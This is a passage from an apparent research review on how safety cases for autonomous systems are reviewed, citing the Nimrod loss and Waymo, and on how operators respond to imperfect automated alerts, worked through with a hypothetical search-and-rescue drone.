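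Consumer Reports draws the opposite conclusion about what to do. It warns that without meaningful independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It suggests that NHTSA either evaluate the cases itself or require independent experts to do so. If qualified reviewers are scarce, training more seems better than dropping the review. However, a regulator that requires reviews before it has enough reviewers will get either long delays or superficial approvals.

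Even a well-qualified reviewer has little guidance on when to approve a case. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Provision of sufficient confidence in the required behaviour*, part of the University of York's guidance on robots and autonomous systems, describes the necessary level of confidence as a subjective judgement, and its "Practical guidance" section contains only "To be determined". Standards can help in some fields, but in others reviewers may have to decide case by case according to the risk.

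### Review inside the company

Much of the reviewing happens before a regulator sees anything. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes the "case credibility assessment" used by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Its top-down part checks whether the claims and reasoning justify the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. Its bottom-up part checks whether the evidence is good enough for the claims that depend on it. This division resembles the one between a safety argument and a confidence argument, but a single review covers both. For the drone, the top-down part should expose the inference from volunteers to lost walkers, and the bottom-up part should reveal that staff counted late alerts as successes.

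Waymo (2026) says that its driving system goes through a rigorous safety review, with formal acceptance criteria, before it operates on public roads. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the review works, because they would need to know how often it has delayed or stopped a release and what faults it missed. Some of the missed faults are public. Claims Journal reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. These failures show that a developer's own approval can leave serious faults for others to find, but they don't prove that Waymo's review is poor. It may have caught many other faults, and the company's overall crash record is good.

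OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved three organisations, including an independent adviser. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

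The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2004. A Ministry of Defence project team was the customer and completed the last phase, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fire probably began when fuel reached a very hot air duct. The safety case listed a fire hazard involving that duct, but nobody had assessed it properly. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the duct hazard, which the project team later classed as "tolerable".

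*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the Nimrod safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Haddon-Cave blamed how the work was done and did not reject safety cases as such. He believed that a careful one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The reviewers missed the problem for ordinary reasons. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave its customer and QinetiQ the misleading impression at handover meetings that the work was complete. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ did not read them either, sent an inadequately briefed representative to the crucial meeting, and still indicated that it was satisfied. Anyone who went through the list of hazards could have seen, without any theory of confidence,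 how many were unresolved.

These failures arose from a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. That belief made the safety case seem like a formality. A good operating record can be evidence of safety, but this one discouraged people from looking for a hazard it had not yet revealed.

Because independence alone was no protection, the UN draft's requirement for an independent reviewer would be more useful if the reviewer had to show what they read, which faults they found and how the manufacturer responded.

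### Does arguing for safety encourage bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks careless work is only part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Engineers already try to build safe systems and usually believe they have succeeded. If they are then asked to argue that the system is safe, they will mostly repeat what they have already considered. In her view, safety engineering adds something only when it aims to show that the system is unsafe.

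The reviewer may then adopt the same bias. Suppose the drone's developer flew trials over short grass and deep heather but based the case on the results from grass. Every statement in the case could be true, and a reviewer who checked each one would find no error. The reviewer would have to think of heather independently to notice the omission.

Hawkins describes two related criticisms. Developers often write the case after finishing the design, when a serious objection would be expensive to address and they are under pressure to show that the system is safe. They may also treat the case as paperwork to satisfy a rule. Both make the bias worse, because by that stage hardly anybody on the project wants to find a fault.

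Nimrod fits this objection closely, but one example can't show whether safety cases produce more bias than the alternatives. Someone filling in a checklist can also believe the system is safe and stop looking for problems. A written argument at least lets people challenge its claims, if anyone is willing to. The objection seems strongest when only the regulator is responsible for challenging the safety case.

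Several of the methods described earlier also try to make developers look for flaws in their own arguments. In eliminative argumentation, engineers must list their doubts first. BlackBerry QNX asks them to argue that the system is unsafe, and Assurance 2.0 lets anyone attach a defeater to a claim. Hawkins proposes making such challenges part of the sequence in which people write the case.

### Hawkins's method

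Hawkins, who also led the 2011 proposal for separate confidence arguments, believes that existing notations are good enough and that the process needs to change. His method has six stages:

1. Propose one level of the safety argument, consisting of a claim, a strategy and the claims beneath it.
2. Look for significant challenges to that level.
3. Choose a response to each challenge.
4. Carry out the responses, then return to the first stage for the next level down.
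5. Have people who did not work on the case review it.
6. Monitor the system in service and update the case.

The method still begins with a claim that the system is safe, so it doesn't reverse the aim as fully as Leveson wants. But the claim is only a proposal, and the developer must look for reasons it could be false before building on it. A challenge can be an argument or contrary evidence, including evidence that doesn't exist yet but could realistically appear later.

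The developer can respond in five ways: rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitor for evidence that the challenge has come true. Hawkins demonstrates these responses on an insulin pump, the same kind of device he and his colleagues used in 2011.

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | A confidence argument about how engineers wrote and checked the document |
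| Users may modify the pump | A rebuttal: tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| People may not follow the user's guide | An operational argument covering training and independent audits |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete | A confidence argument about how the team made the list, and a way for users to report new hazards |
| Experience with other pumps shows a risk of allergic reactions | A new hazard on the list and a new claim in the safety argument |

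The last challenge is the most valuable because it leads to a claim about a danger that the first version left out. The answer on tampering is also better than the one from 2011, which relied partly on no one having reported any. The new answer relies on tests, though the development team supplies both the tests and the judgement that nobody could credibly modify the pump.

The example also shows how much the method depends on what people think of. The 2011 version of the pump's argument listed electric shock as a hazard. The 2025 version starts with only low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and the challenges add allergic reactions but not electric shock. Hawkins deliberately simplified the example, so the omission doesn't count as a failed test of the method. But a real team could go through every stage, record several sensible challenges and still miss a hazard that another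 team had already written down. Hawkins expects independent reviewers to help by bringing in contrary evidence from elsewhere.

For the drone, the main benefit would be that the developer had to challenge the step from trials to real searches when writing it down, before anyone had booked the volunteers. Somebody might then have pointed out that injured walkers lie under bracken in dark coats, and that people also get lost in winter. Adding winter flights and dark coats to the plan would have cost far less than running a second set of trials after a reviewer had rejected the first.

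Developers may still choose challenges they can easily answer. Hawkins tells them to concentrate on the significant ones and accepts that some levels of the argument may have none. This keeps the work manageable, but the developer who decides which challenges are significant also wants to finish the case. A reviewer could test for this by listing challenges before reading the developer's list. If the developer's list lacked several of the serious ones, the reviewer would have good reason to distrust the rest of the case.

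Hawkins also wants developers to keep a record of challenges they have answered, so readers can see that somebody looked for problems. The risk of lawsuits may discourage this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worries that American courts could force companies to hand over their safety cases, and it wants to prevent opponents from using internal safety analyses as admissions in a lawsuit. A company that expects its record to appear in court has a reason to list fewer doubts. Legal protection might encourage more honest records, but it could also make it harder for injured people to prove that a company knew about a danger.

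Hawkins has so far demonstrated the method only on the pump, and leaves larger examples and trials by independent developers to later work. The method is a sensible answer to the objection, but the pump example doesn't show whether teams that use it find more faults than they otherwise would.

### Evidence that assurance cases work

Researchers have studied the quality of real arguments, but usually on a small scale. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) examined three safety cases from air traffic management and nuclear waste disposal. They found several kinds of faulty reasoning, such as leaving out key evidence, and used them to build a checklist for authors and reviewers. The study shows that such faults can remain in serious industrial documents, but three cases are too few to show how common they are. A bad argument also doesn't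 necessarily mean that the system is unsafe.

NASA paid for a broader review, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), in which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They organised their findings around seven claimed benefits of assurance cases and set out the evidence for and against each. Their study design can show why practitioners value assurance cases and how the benefits might arise, but not whether systems with assurance cases have fewer accidents than similar systems without them.

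That comparison is hard to make because whole industries tend to adopt safety cases at once, as North Sea operators did after Piper Alpha, and companies keep most of their cases confidential.

Agreement between reviewers should be much easier to measure. A researcher could give the same case to 20 reviewers working separately and compare their verdicts. The comparison would have to allow for chance, because two reviewers who each approve nine cases in ten at random will agree 82% of the time. The students in Cyra and Górski's experiment gave noticeably different answers when they judged the same step twice. However, they were not professional reviewers, and the experiment did not measure whether they could find serious faults.

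Comparing lists of faults would be more informative than comparing verdicts. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults in the drone's case and another finds 10, with six on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the faults that the first found. If the two worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the second probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. If both tend to overlook the same things, the true number will be higher. An experimenter could avoid this problem by planting known faults in a case and counting how many each reviewer finds. The same experiment could test Hawkins's method, or the claim that separate confidence arguments make reviewing easier.

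It could also test automated reviewers. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using language models to review assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation. Unlike the Nimrod's reviewers, a model would at least process every page, but it might still fail to detect that nobody had flown the drone over snow.

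## How do operators respond to alerts that are sometimes wrong?

Once a reviewer has approved the search drone, its operator must decide how to respond to each alert. Most alerts will probably be false even if the detector is good, because the drone photographs a lot of moorland and very few people. The number of walkers the team finds depends partly on how those false alerts affect the operator.

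### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory sorts a detector's results into four kinds. If somebody is in the scene, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If nobody is there, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

The drone's detector scores each scene for how likely it is to contain a person, and the drone raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more walkers who are barely visible, but it also causes more false alarms from sheep and boulders. To reduce both missed people and false alarms, the developer needs a better detector or better images.

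Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of scenes contain a person, and that the detector has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 scenes, 100 contain a person and 9,900 do not. The drone raises 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, so the share of alerts that are true is

95 / (95 + 495) = 16%.

About five in six of the drone's alerts are false, although its detector is right about 95% of scenes. The hit rate is the chance of an alert when somebody is there, but the operator needs to know the chance that somebody is there when the drone raises an alert. That chance depends on how rarely scenes contain people. If only one scene in 1,000 contained a person, fewer than 2% of alerts would be true. Getty, Swets and colleagues noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that warnings are often mostly false even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold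 very strict.

The next table shows what happens if the developer moves the threshold. It assumes that the scores for scenes with and without people form two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

| Threshold | People detected, out of 100 | False alarms in 9,900 empty scenes | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1,660 | 6% |
| As above | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| High | 83 | 99 | 46% |
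| Very high | 58 | 10 | 85% |

Even the high threshold, at which most alerts are still false, would fall short of the 90% detection rate that Goal 1 requires. Missing a walker is also much worse than looking at a picture of a sheep. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025) makes the same argument for AI that checks pills, where a false alarm causes a short interruption but a miss could give a patient the wrong medicine. This reasoning favours a low threshold as long as the operator keeps looking at the pictures.

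### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance means not acting when it gives none. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) uses the example of a smoke detector. People comply if they leave the building when it sounds, and they rely on it if they stay inside while it is silent. The drone's operator complies by examining an alert, and relies on the drone by planning the next flight instead of watching the video when there are no alerts.

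In the early 2000s the researcher Joachim Meyer proposed that false alarms reduce compliance, because people learn that an alert often means nothing. He expected misses to reduce reliance, because people learn that silence is not safe and start watching the raw data themselves, which takes attention away from their other work.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how separate these effects are. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which showed a failure in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that announced failures without error. A third group's aid caught every failure but also raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error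 to expect.

Misses had no visible effect on compliance. After a true alarm, students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge first. This group was also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid.

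The false alarms also reduced reliance, which the simple theory doesn't predict. This aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But their joystick control during silent periods was worse than that of students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. One of several explanations Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may convince people that the aid is generally unreliable.

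This is fairly weak evidence for a general rule that false alarms are worse than misses, because each group had about eight students and the aid was wrong in 40% of trials. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) reached a different conclusion with student pilots. Their compliance also fell as false alerts became more common, but their flying improved, and misses appeared to be the more harmful error.

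### The drone collision-avoidance experiment

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) addressed the explanation about noticeability by making false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Sixty-eight participants monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. According to Yamani, a co-author, the experiment compared an aid that was always right with three that were right 70% of the time. One mainly raised false alarms, another mainly missed collisions, and the third was apparently not biased either way. Participants rated their trust on two questionnaires, and the experimenters measured compliance and reliance separately.

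Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's theory predicts. This happened even though neither error was easier to notice, so differences in noticeability can't fully explain why the two errors affect behaviour differently. They may still explain why false alarms did extra damage in the 2006 experiment.

Trust, by contrast, fell by a similar amount whichever error the aid made, and grew during the experiment only when the aid was perfect. The rescue team therefore could not tell from a trust rating whether an operator had begun to ignore alerts or had become afraid to look away from the video, and the two problems need different remedies. Yamani also reports that trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not for their effect on reliance. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017), an earlier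 experiment with 88 participants, starts from the simpler idea that people have one kind of trust in a system's signals and another in its silence.

People seem to simplify in a similar way when they decide what a warning is worth. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), participants chose how much to pay for warnings with different error rates. Their choices fitted a rule of thumb that doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. When the danger was rare, they did not lower their offers enough to reflect the cost of extra false alarms. A rescue team buying a drone might make the same mistake, since few of the drone's images would show a lost walker.

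Yamani calls the error rate of about 30% unrealistically high and plans to study more reliable systems. A single reliability figure is hard to transfer from one setting to another. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites a rule that an aid less than about 70 to 75% reliable may be worse than none. The search drone's detector is far above that limit, at 95% reliable across all scenes, but only 16% of its alerts are true, and the operator's experience mostly reflects this lower figure.

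### Does a system that cries wolf lose its audience?

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) is the best-known laboratory evidence for the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm that is often false. In the experiment, 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

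Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they are true, is usually a poor strategy, though it feels reasonable. If 75% of alarms are true and the operator can't check them, answering all of them is right 75% of the time. Answering a random 75% is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. The loss would be much worse for the search drone, where 95 of the 590 alerts (16%) show a person. An operator who examined a random 16% of the alerts would look at only about 15 of those 95. Examining all 590 at half a minute each would take about five hours, which is tedious but possible if several people share the work.

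Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied field data on 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

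The study compared only five centres, according to its conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), so it could easily miss a moderate effect. The false-alarm rate also depends on how a false alarm is defined. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisances. They based this partly on how often and when controllers responded, so an alert could count as a nuisance because the controller had already dealt with the problem.

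*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a much less reliable system. The study examined 315 alerts from West African airspace between January and November 2023, and experts found that 313 of them (99.4%) were false. In 229 cases, the software had displayed one aircraft as two and warned that they were about to collide. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while seven said they suppressed alerts because there were so many. None of the alerts led to an incident. However, two true alerts are far too few to show whether controllers would respond to a real conflict, and the controllers also had other, more accurate warnings.

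Evidence from medicine is closer to the drone's situation because the AI looks for something a person might overlook. *The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy* compares two systems that mark possible growths on live video of the bowel. Both were highly sensitive, but one raised many more false alarms. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 50.4% of examinations with the system that raised fewer false alarms, 43.4% with the other system, and 44.3% without AI. The researchers attribute the difference between the systems to alarm fatigue, which is plausible, but the two products may also differ in other ways that affect what doctors find.

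False alarms seem to do less harm when people can judge the danger for themselves. Air traffic controllers can see both aircraft on a screen and anticipate a conflict. The drone's operator usually learns about a walker only from the alert, and so is more like the students than the controllers. It might help to send the operator the image that triggered the alert.

### What calibrated trust means and how to measure it

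With the illustrative figures above, an operator whose trust matched the drone's actual performance would expect about one alert in six to be true and the drone to miss about five walkers in 100. Saying simply that the operator does or doesn't trust the drone would not describe these expectations very well.

An operator who trusts the drone too much may stop thinking about the ground it could have missed. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes some US Army operators who trust their drones too little. They land them by hand although the automatic landing is highly reliable, so they have to follow a complex checklist with more opportunities for error.

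Researchers commonly measure trust with questionnaires, such as a 12-item checklist with answers on a seven-point scale. A high score shows that someone trusts the system, but researchers must compare it with the system's performance to judge whether that trust is well calibrated. They can also measure behaviour by comparing how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid in the 2006 experiment agreed with 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones, so they could often tell the two apart. Participants in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) were much less selective. They followed an aid's advice 75% of the time on eight trials where following it gave better results, and 68% on four trials where the aid was wrong.

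### Why people who say they trust a system may not use it

That experiment also measured trust by questionnaire. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth (0.45²) of the variation in compliance. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed many such studies and found that the correlation across people was generally quite low.

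Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators manage four simulated tasks at once. The aviators could hand any task to an automated helper, and the computer prompted them to when their performance dropped. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used the helper. They used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, but each trial lasted only five minutes, so they may not have had time to notice the difference in reliability. With only 17 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest relationship.

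The aviators were, however, more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload, presumably because they were busy, whatever they thought of the helper. (Ranes and colleagues call accepting prompts "compliance", but they use "reliance" for the share of time the helper was switched on, which is not the meaning used here.) The search drone's operator might likewise accept a doubtful alert at the end of a long day, or dismiss it, because checking it takes effort.

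Standard questionnaires can also miss differences in trust. Wilson and colleagues gave 22 Army drone operators a simulated hour-long mission with an aid that announced enemy vehicles. The aid's reports were 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the other half. Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, but operators with the more accurate aid agreed more strongly that, when uncertain, they believed the system rather than themselves. The gap in trust was widest among the most tired operators. Wilson and colleagues recruited fewer people than planned and divided them by fatigue as well as accuracy, so the result about tiredness is tentative and needs further testing.

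### First impressions and experience

Trust also depends on the order in which people see a system succeed and fail. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) asked participants to sort simulated security alerts with the help of an AI tool. Participants who saw the tool succeed early tended to accept its later recommendations with little scrutiny, while those who received misleading recommendations early kept checking and overriding it, even after it improved. Confident wording also made people more likely to accept a recommendation.

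This fits everyday experience, but the study is weak evidence. Malamas and Koutras don't report the number of participants or any statistical tests, and not all of the participants were professional analysts. They also say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear why only some people saw errors early. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) offers some independent support. In that experiment, an aid's initial reliability affected people's trust, but their trust did not follow later changes in its reliability, even though they received immediate feedback on their own performance.

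If early impressions last, a rescue team could misjudge its detector after an update or a change in conditions. An operator who learned to dismiss alerts from version 3.2 might keep dismissing them from a much better version 3.3. Someone who learned on easy summer flights might trust the drone too much in winter. Practicing with a realistic mix of true and false alerts before the first real search seems sensible, though none of these experiments tested it.

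One unreliable machine can also make operators trust other machines less. In the master's thesis *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two simulated drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, they also trusted and used the other less, although it made no errors. A team that flies a new drone alongside an older, less reliable one may therefore benefit less from the new drone than its test results suggest.

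*Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 drone operators. Those with at least 100 hours of flying crewed aircraft rated drones as less trustworthy than the others did, although the two groups had the same general tendency to trust automation. The survey collected opinions and did not observe anyone at work, so it can't show whether the pilots were too sceptical or the other operators had overlooked weaknesses.

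## Does showing the evidence behind an alert improve an operator's trust and decisions?

The search drone could send its operator an alert with the photograph that triggered it, a confidence level such as "likely" or "possible", a reason such as "human outline beside a rucksack", or a record of how often its past alerts were right. Researchers have tested all four kinds of evidence, mostly on students in simulations.

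An improvement could mean three things. Operators may say they trust the drone more. Their trust may become better calibrated, so that they accept more true alerts and fewer false ones. Or their decisions may improve overall, so that the team finds more walkers in the same time. Higher trust alone is the least useful result, because the drone may not be reliable enough to justify it.

### Alerts with graded likelihood

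A likelihood alarm uses graded levels to show how probable the reported event is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a likelihood alarm with an ordinary two-level alarm. Graduate students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons and other prohibited items, which appeared in 30% of the images. The ordinary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images where the automated aid was less certain.

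Six students used an aid that judged 70% of images correctly, six used one that was 80% accurate, and six used one that was 90% accurate. Zhou told them how accurate their aid was. They each judged 100 images with each type of alarm and had nine seconds per image. The extra levels applied to most images when the aid was poor, but to few when it was good:

| Message | 70% accurate aid: images per 100 | Share with a prohibited item | 90% accurate aid: images per 100 | Share with a prohibited item |
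|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 13 | 69% | 27 | 89% |
| Warning | 29 | 41% | 7 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 35 | 20% | 9 | 22% |
| Safe | 23 | 9% | 57 | 2% |

Zhou scored the students by sensitivity (d′), which measures how well a person separates images with a prohibited item from images without one. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The best aid found 90% of the items and raised false alarms on 10% of the other images, so its d′ was 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56.

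With the ordinary alarm, the students always did better than the aid alone, reaching a d′ of about 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8 as the aid improved. With the likelihood alarm and the best aid, they reached only 1.87. Somebody who makes both kinds of error equally often would judge 92% of images correctly at a d′ of 2.8 and 83% at 1.87. The students would have done better here by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", and following the aid every time.

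The likelihood alarm's harm with the 90% accurate aid was statistically significant (p = 0.003). Its apparent benefit with the 70% accurate aid was only a trend and could be due to chance. Zhou still recommends likelihood alarms for less accurate aids, arguing that graded advice carries more information and makes people look harder.

Zhou attributes the harm to stress and confusion from the ambiguous messages. Another possibility is that "Warning" and "Possible safe" encouraged the students to overrule an aid that was better than they were. Zhou estimates that most of them would have had a d′ of about 2 without help, and 1.87 is close to that. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, say that operators commonly rely too little on an alarm system, so they and the system together do worse than the system alone.

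The size of the effect is very uncertain because each group had only six people. Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the aid, which is questionable because the study's main finding is that people can do worse than the aid.

The trust ratings mostly varied too much to distinguish the alarms. The only significant difference was in how reliable the students considered the 90% accurate aid, which they rated highest with a third format that hid every image the aid judged safe. That format would have hidden three of the 30 prohibited items in every 100 images, so higher trust here went with less opportunity to notice the aid's errors.

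Earlier experiments were more favourable to likelihood alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, had participants do an alarm task and a second task at the same time. Trust, compliance and performance on both tasks were higher with a likelihood alarm than with a two-level one. When participants could also check alerts against raw data, they did better on the alarm task with either type. Checking made them do worse on the second task only with the two-level alarm, apparently because the likelihood levels helped them decide where to focus. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found that participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four alarm levels, more with three, and the most with two.

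Extra alert levels don't always help. The student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* gained nothing from a third level. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that alarms with more levels had no advantage over two-level alarms when checking the raw data took more effort.

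Zhou's experiment doesn't show that a simple alarm would be enough for the drone team, even with a 95% accurate detector. In the experiment, 79% of the best aid's two-level "Danger" messages were true, compared with 50% for the worst aid. With the illustrative figures used earlier, only 16% of the drone's alerts are true, because few scenes contain a person.

Two levels of alert could save the drone's operator a lot of time. Suppose the drone labels an alert "likely" if its score also passes the high threshold from the earlier example, and "possible" if it doesn't. The 590 alerts then divide as follows:

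| Level | Alerts | People among them | Share true | Time to check at half a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 182 | 83 | 46% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| Possible | 408 | 12 | 3% | 3 hours 24 minutes |

The alert levels help an operator decide what to check first, because an operator who starts with the "likely" alerts sees most of the people in the first third of the work. But the levels don't justify skipping the "possible" alerts. An operator who learns to ignore those will miss another 12 people, and the detection rate will drop from 95% to 83%, below the 90% in Goal 1.

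### Raw data that the operator can check

A likelihood level still doesn't tell the operator whether a particular alert is true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied how people respond to alarms when they can check the underlying data. They ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers with a faulty product, while participants also had to order chemicals, which required mental arithmetic. The alarm caught 80% of faults and wrongly flagged 40% of good containers. The researchers varied how common faults were to create five conditions, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true.

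In the first experiment, participants couldn't check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 people for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms. This was often a reasonable choice, since the experimenters penalised ignoring a true alarm and responding to a false one equally, and ignoring alarms left more time for arithmetic. Ignoring that many alarms would be dangerous in a real plant, where missing a fault may be much worse than responding to a false alarm.

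In the second experiment, 80 new participants could open an image that always showed whether the alarm was right. Unlike in the first experiment, nobody ignored 90% of the alarms. When only one alarm in ten was true, most participants didn't believe the alarms and checked nearly all of them, so 98% of decisions were correct. When nine in ten were true, participants often accepted alarms without looking, so only 87% of decisions were correct.

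This is strong evidence that access to raw data can prevent people from ignoring alarms, but the study did not measure trust ratings. The image was also perfect, whereas the drone's photograph may show only a dark patch under bracken. An operator who looks at the photograph can wrongly reject a true alert, so checking will remove some false alarms but also cause a few people to be missed.

Günzler and Manzey's *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems* investigates why participants were much more willing to accept a 10% risk of error by following an alarm than by ignoring one. The cause could be a fear of missing something serious or a general preference for action. Either would help the drone's operator keep checking alerts that are usually false. But if the detector improved so much that most alerts were true, either could lead the operator to send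 parties out without looking at the photographs.

### Reasons for a recommendation

Raw data lets operators form their own judgement, while an explanation of how the machine reached its recommendation helps only if they can compare it with something else.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that tested this for the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants recruited through a university supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering their commander's questions. Over three missions, a software agent recommended 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. The commander's messages contained the information needed to recognise the errors, such as news that a danger had passed.

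The first experiment had three groups of 20 people. One group received only the recommendation. The second group also received a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third received the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour or six hours. The second experiment repeated this with 60 new people, but the map showed hazards on both the original and alternative routes, and the reasons included how the agent had weighed each hazard.

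The following table converts the average numbers of errors into acceptance rates. Trust is on a scale from 12 to 84.

| Experiment and information | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: recommendation only | 93% | 54% | 58.6 |
| 1: with reason | 91% | 19% | 54.4 |
| 1: with reason and age of report | 94% | 44% | 61.6 |
| 2: recommendation only | 69% | 17% | 51.0 |
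| 2: with reason | 68% | 15% | 51.8 |
| 2: with reason and age of report | 74% | 25% | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, showing the reason reduced acceptance of wrong advice by about two-thirds and hardly changed acceptance of correct advice, so participants' reliance on the advice was better calibrated. Their total route-selection score rose from 14.1 to 15.7 out of 18, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). They also reported fewer false threats on the camera feeds, so the reason did not seem to distract them from their other work.

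A likely explanation is that the reason showed participants which fact to check. If the agent said it recommended a detour because of a possible bomb, they could recall whether the commander had reported the road clear. Without the reason, they had the same facts but had to work out which one mattered.

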